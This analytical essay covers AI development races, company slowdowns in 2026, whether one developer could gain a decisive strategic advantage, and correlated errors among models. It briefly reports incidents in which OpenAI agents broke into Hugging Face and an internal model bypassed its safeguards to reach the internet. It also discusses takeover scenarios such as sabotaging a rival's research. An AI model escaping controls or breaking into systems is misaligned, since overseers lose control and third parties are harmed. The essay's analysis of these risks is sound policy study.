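
### Too little competition and too much

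Loury noted that both theory and evidence already suggested that research does best with a middle degree of competition, between a monopoly and a market of many tiny firms. In 2005 the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues found this pattern in data on British industry, where innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the firms are. Two firms that are level earn little until one gets ahead, so more competition makes them innovate harder. But a firm that is well behind may not try to catch up if doing so would only bring it into a price war.

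Frontier AI seems to be on the rising side of the curve or near its top, since a handful of companies spend heavily and stay within months of each other. That is only a guess, because a pattern across British industries doesn't show where the peak lies for AI. This uncertainty makes the effects of some policies hard to predict. Breaking up a dominant developer under antitrust law might speed up research. A rule that let everyone copy the best models for free might slow it down if the leaders could no longer earn back their training costs.

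### Second prizes and taxes

Governments could also change the rewards for developers. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled the rivalry between AI developers as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. In their model, only the most competitive teams find it worth entering. They suggested that governments offer to buy a system that falls somewhat short of the best, as a second prize, and tax the winner more heavily the less friendly its AI is to people. One of them explained these policies in a World Economic Forum article, *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*.

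A numerical case shows that these two policies have opposite effects on progress. Suppose that only the strongest team enters, and that its chance of success is

$$\frac{a\,x}{b+x}$$

where $x$ is its investment, $a$ is the highest chance it could ever reach and $b$ measures how hard the problem is. Naudé and Dimitri assume that the team tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible, and that money matters only because it won't accept an expected loss. It therefore keeps investing until it would just expect to break even. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs $c$, it invests $a/c - b$.

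If $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.25, the team invests 1 unit and has a 25% chance of building the most powerful AI. If there is also a second prize, worth half as much as the first and with the same best possible chance of winning it, the team can afford to invest 2 units, and its chance of building the most powerful AI rises to 33%. Without the second prize, a 25% tax on the first would cut the team's investment to half a unit and its chance to 17%, and a 50% tax would make it give up.

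The World Economic Forum article says the second prize would make competition less intense but would also justify more investment. Both may be true, because a team that can gain from coming close has less reason to gamble on safety and more money to spend. The prize might be worthwhile for a government that wants safer AI, but one that wants delay should prefer the tax. However, the tax could be hard to collect from a company that may just have built the most powerful technology in the world.

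### Giving up safety to win

Models specifically of AI races are usually about how careful the developers will be, and some leave out the arrival date. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity between teams, $e$, ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

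Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s\,e$ to it. But it would have won one time in $n$ anyway, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

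or at complete safety if this is more than 1. With $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the teams are only half as hostile, so that $e$ is 0.5, two teams take no risks at all, but five still have a 60% chance of disaster.

More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the teams know how capable each of them is. With two fully hostile teams and $\mu$ equal to 1, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that it would not have if it were guessing. Some proposed regulations would make developers publish how fast they are progressing, which could have this effect. Developers could avoid it by reporting to a regulator in confidence.

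Adding teams usually increases the danger in this model, but Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams can make the outcome safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with many teams.

The model does not show whether more teams would bring AI sooner, because the scores determine which team finishes first but not when. Its result is about safety, so it does not support the claim that competition accelerates AI.

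### When regulation helps the racers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does include time, by modelling a race that lasts for a fixed number of development steps. A careful team completes one step per round. A team that ignores safety completes $s$ steps per round, but has a probability $p$ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Teams also earn money at each step, except that a careless team that is caught earns nothing for that step. Over time, teams imitate whichever strategy has been doing better.

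In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose the prize is 100 and a careless team is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Two careful teams split the prize and get 50 each. Two careless teams also split the prize but finish sooner, so in the same length of time they earn 75 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If a careless team races a careful one, the careless team earns 150, multiplied by the same chance, and the careful team gets nothing.

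| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against careful | Does a safety rule help the teams? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and 0 | No, it makes them worse off |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 and 0 | Yes |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 and 0 | No effect, they learn to be careful anyway |

Han and colleagues show that regulation helps when

$$1-\frac{1}{s} < p < 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

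which is between 33% and 78% in this example. Below the lower limit, two careless teams do better than two careful ones, so a rule that forces them to be careful costs them more than it saves. Above the upper limit, carelessness is so likely to end badly that it doesn't spread. With more teams the upper limit rises, and regulation helps over a wider range, because it becomes likelier that at least one team cuts corners and wins.

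In a long race, by contrast, the prize is remote, so income from each step matters more, and careful strategies usually spread on their own. Han and colleagues find that teams in long races are sometimes more cautious than is good for them, in which case a government could improve their welfare by encouraging risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which applies a similar model to networks of unequal firms, also finds that the best behaviour for the group depends on how long the race will last.

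Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the racing teams earn, so these results don't count harm to people outside the race. They also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the other teams, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same, but that version leaves out outsiders too. A 20% chance of disaster may be a reasonable business risk when a team would lose only its own investment, but not when the disaster would be a catastrophe for everyone, so the model doesn't justify leaving such a race unregulated.

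In Han and colleagues' model, a race of 100 steps takes 100 rounds if both teams are careful and about 67 if both are careless. But they assumed that careless teams move 1.5 times as fast, so the model isn't evidence that skipping safety work would save real developers a third of their time.

### Spending and its other causes

Since 2023 the largest developers have stayed close together and spent enormous sums, as one would expect in a patent race. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, and describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

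It is much harder to say how much of the spending is due to rivalry, because companies would build data centres even without rivals if they expected enough customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 version of ChatGPT in September 2026 because its new model, Astra, was using so much computing power. A monopolist without enough computing power to serve its customers would also want more chips.

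Cheaper computing is another explanation for the pace of progress. When the same money buys more calculations each year, every developer can train a better model, whether or not it is worried about its rivals. Investors also add to the pace because they can pay for years of research before it makes a profit. Some invest because they think one company will win most of the market, so their money is partly an effect of the race. Others may simply expect AI to be useful.

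If the best model came from a different company every few months, that would show that the companies were close competitors, but not whether their rivalry sped up or slowed down progress. They would also keep overtaking each other if they all benefited from cheaper chips and released their models at different times of year.

A single developer would probably release new models more slowly, because they would mostly replace its own old ones and it could postpone a release by six months without losing customers. On the other hand, it would keep all the profits and wouldn't repeat a competitor's experiments. I suspect rivalry has sped up frontier AI progress overall, but we can't tell from the spending figures alone whether it accounts for a tenth of the pace or half of it.

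### Slowing down alone

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. This looks like good evidence that competition makes restraint harder. But in several cases that same year, a company slowed down without waiting for its rivals.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and in October Amodei wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company's announcements. Holding back a finished model lets rivals catch up in the market, but it need not slow the company's research, because its staff can go on using the model.

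OpenAI slowed its AI development in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, on models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and adds that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it also moved resources to safety. Some work on Astra remained suspended until it met stricter security requirements, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. OpenAI would not say when the slowdown started or when it expected to return to its normal pace.

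The effect on OpenAI's products seems to have been small. By 11 September the company had launched Astra and could not meet demand for it. Siddiqui reports that by then Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies, and that agreement might be difficult.

OpenAI didn't wait for one. Later in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and got onto the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively, but that statement doesn't show by how much. A company short of computing power may lose less by pausing than it seems to, if it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

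Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. It also held back the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that Anthropic moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

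### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called the six weeks substantial because the American developers are so close to each other. He added that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead. The delay therefore concedes much more to OpenAI or Google than to a Chinese company.

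It also prevents more progress than it would have a year earlier. If Anthropic now develops its models 1.9 times as fast as it did then, as METR estimates, it achieves in six weeks what would have taken about 11 weeks at the old pace. But Anthropic would lose that much progress only if all research stopped. It could still improve its existing models, and it released new versions of two of them, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

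The company's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that a major index provider added the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is poor evidence that the market approved of the delay. AI stocks had fallen in September, when several AI leaders called for a general slowdown, according to Martin. The two reactions don't necessarily conflict, because a delay at one company has different implications for investors than a slowdown across the industry.

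Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It also warned there that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. That criticism is fair, but the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences.

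The prospectus also said the purpose was to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Preventing theft protects the public if the thief would have misused the model. It also protects Anthropic's lead, since a rival with the weights would have caught up at once. Part of the delay therefore served to keep Anthropic ahead, and a purely selfish company might have accepted that part too.

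OpenAI's pauses may have a similar explanation. They followed incidents in which its systems had broken into another company or escaped its own controls, and more such incidents could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits. In the model by Han and colleagues, developers learn to be careful without regulation when carelessness is very likely to hurt them. None of these pauses was a response to a danger that falls almost entirely on other people, which would be a harder test of whether developers will be careful without regulation.

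### Whether the rivals slowed too

The clearest sign that competition weakens restraint may be the gap between Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. The safety argument for waiting is the same in both cases, but a company falls behind its rivals only if it waits alone. Reuters also attributes the gap to pressure from investors. The comparison isn't perfect, because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may get longer, and because recommending a law is easier for a company than obeying one.

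Within a day of Amodei's September essay, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had publicly endorsed a slowdown. Altman explained that pacing meant progress would continue quickly, but less quickly than it could have, because safety checks and monitoring have significant costs, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). In November he wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

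The companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month OpenAI paused. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes commentary and isn't a strong source. Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow.

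These releases don't prove that the rivals ignored the call. A company trains a model for months before releasing it, so a release in November is weak evidence of how much training its developer started that month. If Google had cut its research in half in October, its customers might not have noticed until the following year.

The pauses also don't show how much slower the field became. Altman's definition of pacing compares actual progress with the progress that would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. We also can't compare today's AI industry with one that has the same chips, methods and investors but only one developer. Without such a comparison, people can credit the same rapid progress to competition, cheaper computing or a run of good ideas.

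Better records would help answer the narrower question of how one developer reacts when another slows down. In the models, a follower might speed up because it has a chance to overtake, while a leader might slow down because nobody is close behind. Evaluators inside several companies could compare how much computing power each company used for training in the weeks before and after a rival's pause. If the others usually sped up, a voluntary pause would delay the field less than it delayed the company that paused. If they usually slowed down, even one company's pause would delay the whole field somewhat.

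## Whether one developer could pull far ahead of the rest

During an intelligence explosion, the leading American developers might have very different capabilities even if they were no further apart in time than they are today, because each week would bring far more progress.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to let a project dominate the world completely, though it could choose not to use them. He argued that whether any project gets such an advantage depends on how the gap between projects compares with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it lasts for decades, several projects go through it together and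 a three-month lead hardly matters. If it lasts a few months or years, either outcome is possible.

Bostrom still thought the leader had a good chance in a slower takeoff. He expected growth to speed up sharply after what he called the crossover, when the AI system does most of the work of improving itself. A blog summary of his chapter, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 5* (2020), quotes him as saying that this makes a decisive advantage more likely "even if the takeoff is not fast". Before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on the book, that the rest of the world is then presumably improving about as fast as the leader.

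The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the same discussion that a small project would need an enormous jump in productivity. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments would be more likely to seize a company's assets than to be overpowered by it. But he agreed that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. For example, if AI research became the most important resource overnight, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% of what matters.

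Christiano thought clear communication could make such a surprise much less likely. Investors and governments now watch AI companies closely, so a company probably couldn't become that important entirely unnoticed. But Christiano's argument is about companies, and he has said a major country could plausibly pull ahead of the others and easily win a war. A company that worked with its government, or took control of it, would not need to defeat an army by itself.

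### Four months at ten times the pace

Suppose that two developers are four months apart and both progress at today's pace. The leader then automates its research and immediately works ten times as fast. Over the next four months, it makes 40 months of progress, measured at today's pace, while the follower makes four, so its lead grows from four months to 40.

If the follower now speeds up to the same pace, the gap stops growing. The follower is still four months behind on the calendar, but that gap equals more than three years of progress at today's pace. If the follower never speeds up, the gap widens by nine months of today's progress every month and exceeds nine years by the end of the first year. If it can copy the leader quickly enough to stay within two weeks of it, the gap is at most five months of today's progress.

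An instant jump to ten times the pace is unrealistic. In the model by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Suppose the follower improves at today's pace for four months, reaches the level where the leader started, and then follows the same curve.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Doublings the leader has completed | Leader's software compared with the follower's | Gap in months of today's progress |
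|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 times as good | 4 |
| 10.5 | 3 | 2.7 times as good | 6 |
| 15 | 6 | 6.6 times as good | 12 |
| 17 | 9 | 24 times as good | 21 |

By the last row, the leader is working more than ten times as fast as it did at the start. The gap is 21 months instead of 40 because the leader reached that pace only at the end of the four months. The leader's advantage has still grown from less than twofold to 24-fold, although the follower has made no mistakes and its delay on the calendar hasn't changed.

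This advantage may not last. If software can't improve further after nine doublings, the follower reaches the same limit four months later. The leader can make the advantage permanent only by using those four months to stop the follower. Breaking into the follower's computers and sabotaging its research might take days, but building enough weapons to defeat a major power would probably take much longer, even with excellent plans.

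In this example, the gap always equals the leader's progress over the past four months, so it widens while research accelerates and narrows when research slows. If the returns to research effort, $r$, are below 1, a follower on the same curve gets closer to the leader's level without copying anything. Wu raises this possibility when he objects that a leader might hit a bottleneck and let the others catch up.

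### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who later founded the AI Futures Project, used history to argue that a short lead could be enough to give one AI project a decisive advantage. He claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, a 30-year lead would have let one country conquer the world. By his rough estimate, the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between three years and about four months should give the same advantage. He estimated a more than 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

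Many people objected that, to pull far ahead, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that it only needs more secret innovations than any single rival. If a developer has 30 secrets and five rivals have ten each, the developer is 20 ahead of every rival, even though the rivals have up to 50 between them. The rivals could pool their secrets, but he thought that would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends so much on a few talented people talking face to face.

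A few months later he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had mistakenly confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. The same thing happens in the table above, where each developer relies only on its own research.

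Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which helps the leader and the follower equally. The leader's advantage in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. For example, if the leader has 40 secret ideas and the follower gains ten ideas a month, the leader is four months ahead. If public research then speeds up until the follower gains 100 a month, and the leader's secret ideas have grown only to 60, the lead falls to about 18 days.

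Kokotajlo concluded that a project contributing only a small share of general progress would struggle to keep its lead. That supports Hanson's view that advances spread too quickly for one project to get far ahead. But Kokotajlo also guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably get a decisive advantage.

His correction matters most if AI speeds up research everywhere at about the same time. But in a software-driven explosion, much of the acceleration would come from AI systems inside a few companies, so a smaller share of the leader's progress would come from public research. The companies would then be more like the two cars without the wind.

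### How far behind the followers are

Recent leads have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that GPT-4 led its Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for even four months. The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures are for models, so a company may sometimes have replaced its own model at the top. Even so, it is unlikely that any developer has recently held a large lead in public models for long.

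It is easier to measure how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which only their developers can run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it measured the lag from the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

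That test favors the followers, because an open-weight model can score slightly lower without the difference being statistically significant. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index (with a 90% interval of 7 to 11). Epoch finds that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

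The real gap may be larger still. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as those tests show. But private tests may exaggerate the gap if outside companies run the open-weight models badly.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The gap was nearly seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because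 it comes from fewer tests.

AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. Later that July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still significantly worse than the newest frontier models. So followers can match ordinary progress in a few months but still take longer to match a large jump.

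All these figures compare the frontier with models that anyone can download, or soon will be able to. To pull far ahead, one developer would also have to outpace the other closed developers, which are usually much closer behind. Chinese developers have been seven months behind on average, according to Epoch AI.

### How capabilities spread

Ideas spread most freely through publication. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their products on it. Developers now have more reason to keep such discoveries secret, but the discoveries still spread when staff leave for other companies. Departing researchers may not be able to take files, but they will remember which approaches worked and which failed.

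Hiring the leading developer's staff would help its rivals less if research ran ten times as fast. A researcher who had to wait six months before joining a competitor would arrive with knowledge as outdated as five-year-old knowledge is today, and would then need time to explain it. If AI systems had made most of the discoveries, the people who left might not understand them well.

Distillation is faster, because a follower can collect millions of a model's answers automatically, but it requires access to the model. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, which left competitors less to learn from. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

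Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on cyberattacks. A model can learn to imitate the answers it sees, but those answers help less with difficult tasks that they seldom cover.

A rival could almost completely close the gap by stealing the leader's model weights. It would then have the same AI systems to do its research and, with equally good chips and staff, could progress at the same rate, only days or weeks behind. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner thought American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights of an AGI.

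Developers can tighten their security, and Bostrom argued that secrets might also leak less in future if AI systems replaced human employees, who may betray a project. The AI systems could all share the project's goals. Wu accepts this but points out that followers can make their own discoveries. Bostrom's argument also requires the developer to have given its systems the right goals, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that developers can't yet count on that.

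Kokotajlo expected that even as research became 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and spying would increase only slightly, because people, companies and governments would work much as before. He wasn't confident, because new AI tools might help spies more than they help security staff. Leaks keep developers close today, but if he was right, the same leaks would leave them much further apart during an intelligence explosion.

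### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can block distillation completely by not releasing its best model, while still using that model for research. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing.

Unreleased models also make the measured gaps less reliable. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public test results. For example, Google DeepMind announced a mathematics system in May 2026 that Epoch's data list as unreleased and without a score.

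The public gap understates the leader's true lead by roughly however much longer the leader keeps its models private than its rivals do. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, as long as Epoch's estimate of the entire open-weight lag. If progress were ten times faster, keeping a model private for six weeks would hide 15 months of progress at today's pace.

Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would eventually "go quiet" and live on money from investors or governments. He pointed out in 2019 that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and that its parent company kept paying. Today's frontier developers spend far more and depend heavily on sales, so most probably couldn't stop selling AI altogether. They could instead sell an older model and keep the newest for their own research. That would bring in less money, especially if a competitor released something better,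 so competition pushes the leader to reveal more than it would like.

### Computing power and money

The table is for a follower with as much compute as the leader. If a chip shortage made each of its doublings take 25% longer, the follower would complete its ninth doubling more than eight months after the leader, instead of four. If extra chips made each doubling 25% quicker, it would finish the ninth slightly before the leader. In this model, a four-month head start is worth about the same as a 25% difference in speed.

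Capital therefore matters almost as much as timing. A leader can use its reputation to attract talented staff and investors, then spend the investors' money on chips that its competitors can no longer get. Its customers also give it data. Kokotajlo's review adds that large companies often lobby for rules that make it harder for others to enter the market. Early access to automated research could make all these advantages grow faster, because the leader would get better products as well as better research tools.

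Other forces help the followers. A large company that starts late may have more money and chips than the leader. Investors who missed buying shares in the leader have a reason to fund its rivals, and chipmakers would rather have several customers than depend on one. Running a follower's model can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, and running 70 copies of it for the same money may not make up for that.

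Whether the leader sells its best research model could matter more than any of these. If it does, competitors can use the model to speed up their own work, and the gap stays small. If it doesn't, only the leader benefits from the acceleration until someone else builds an equivalent.

### Who could still say no

Courts, legislatures, rival companies and foreign governments all limit what a powerful organisation can do. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and rivals who feared this might attack first. A group with secret access to the best AI might use it to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a leader who had automated the government's main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

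These checks also take time to work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that the century of progress since 1925 had taken only ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People and institutions would not have sped up to match. A court that took a year to rule on a developer's conduct would be ruling on technology ten years out of date.

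MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Spreading this infrastructure would help followers keep up in computing power, but only if different organisations controlled the data centres. A company that rented most of them could still be far ahead, unless the host governments were willing to cut it off. Broad access to frontier AI would prevent the leader from keeping the best research tools to itself.

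Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. A court or rival company with AI nearly as good as the leader's could still investigate the leader's claims and resist its attacks. Better AI might even make the world more stable in fields where defence is easier than attack. They also think the need for experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval might keep superhuman AI from transforming other technologies very quickly, which would make it harder for a leader to turn better software into power before others caught up.

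However, the evidence they cite for the spread of technology is Epoch's estimate that open-weight models are four months behind. That gap is reassuring at today's pace, because a four-month-old model can still do most of what the newest one can. If progress were ten times faster, four months would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Today's small gaps are therefore good evidence against one developer pulling far ahead only if followers speed up along with the leader, or if copying becomes faster too.

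Making the best models available to everyone would narrow the gap, but it would also make misuse harder to prevent. AISI notes that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards. The delay before open-weight models catch up gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. A shorter delay would make it harder for one developer to dominate the others, but it would also give criminals the same capabilities sooner.

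## How varied AI technologies are, and what variety does to the odds

Several developers can stay within a few months of each other in capability and still depend on the same technology. If that technology has a limit, they will all reach it at about the same time, and if it leads to an intelligence explosion, they may all go through one. How much protection diversity offers therefore depends on what differs between developers and whether their approaches tend to succeed or fail together.

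### Four kinds of variety

People who hope that diversity will prevent a singularity may have any of these in mind:

- *Research paradigm.* The basic method by which a system learns and decides what to do.
- *Model.* A particular trained system. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are different models, but both are large language models.
- *Developer.* The organisation that trains a model and decides how to use it.
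- *Supplier.* The companies and archives that provide chips and data.

One kind of variety can increase without the others. Google could pursue three paradigms without adding a rival developer, while ten start-ups that trained nearly identical models on the same web text would add rivals but no new approach. The number of developers matters most for preventing one from pulling far ahead of the rest, because only a separate organisation can check the leader. The number of paradigms matters more for whether an intelligence explosion happens at all.

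### One dominant method

Nearly all frontier developers pretrain a large transformer to predict the next fragment of text, often with images as well, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Huh, Cheung and colleagues observed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that AI systems were becoming more alike in design and capabilities, partly because one general model could do jobs that used to need separate programs.

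The best-known critic of this recipe is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in 2025 to start his own company. He favours world models, which learn to predict how a situation changes after an action, such as where a cup ends up when a robot pushes it. A system with a good world model could predict the results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun also co-wrote an argument, cited in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), that language alone can't produce genuine understanding.

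So far, however, the evidence that AI can do part of AI research comes from language models. World models have an obvious use in robotics, but AI research is largely code and text. If world models did help with it, frontier developers could combine them with their existing language models, so a successful alternative might strengthen the dominant approach instead of replacing it.

A new architecture alone may add little variety. Mamba reads text in order and keeps a compressed summary of it, whereas a transformer compares each fragment with earlier ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that an architecture like Mamba's may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. That would make sense if models learn their mistakes mainly from their training data.

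### The same factories and the same internet

Most frontier developers use chips that Nvidia designs. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but TSMC manufactures the advanced processors for all three, using ASML's machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside those processors. Developers also draw on much the same public internet data, including Wikipedia, code on GitHub and the web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl archives.

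A war or major earthquake in Taiwan could therefore delay almost every frontier developer at once, however different their models were. Cheaper chips would speed them all up.

Shared hardware is also a problem for Kevin Kelly's expectation that there will be many kinds of mind. He argued on The Technium that the material a mind runs on strongly influences how it thinks, so AIs on silicon chips would think very differently from people. By the same reasoning, AIs that all run on similar chips should think rather like each other.

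### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones too.

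Two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Anyone who judged variety by the number of companies would have counted two systems where there may have been only one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

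More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They compared each model only with other developers' models, to limit the effect of one model being derived from another.

The pattern also appears in recent frontier models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better, in 400 cases with a known preferred answer. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

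$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.

Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key. Models that answer correctly where the key is wrong all appear to make the same error. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge appeared to err 8% of the time, the correlation would be almost 0.5 even if the judges' real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately adding wrong labels made little difference, but they report this for weaker models, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect. Wrong keys could also help explain why the more accurate models in the older studies looked more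 alike.

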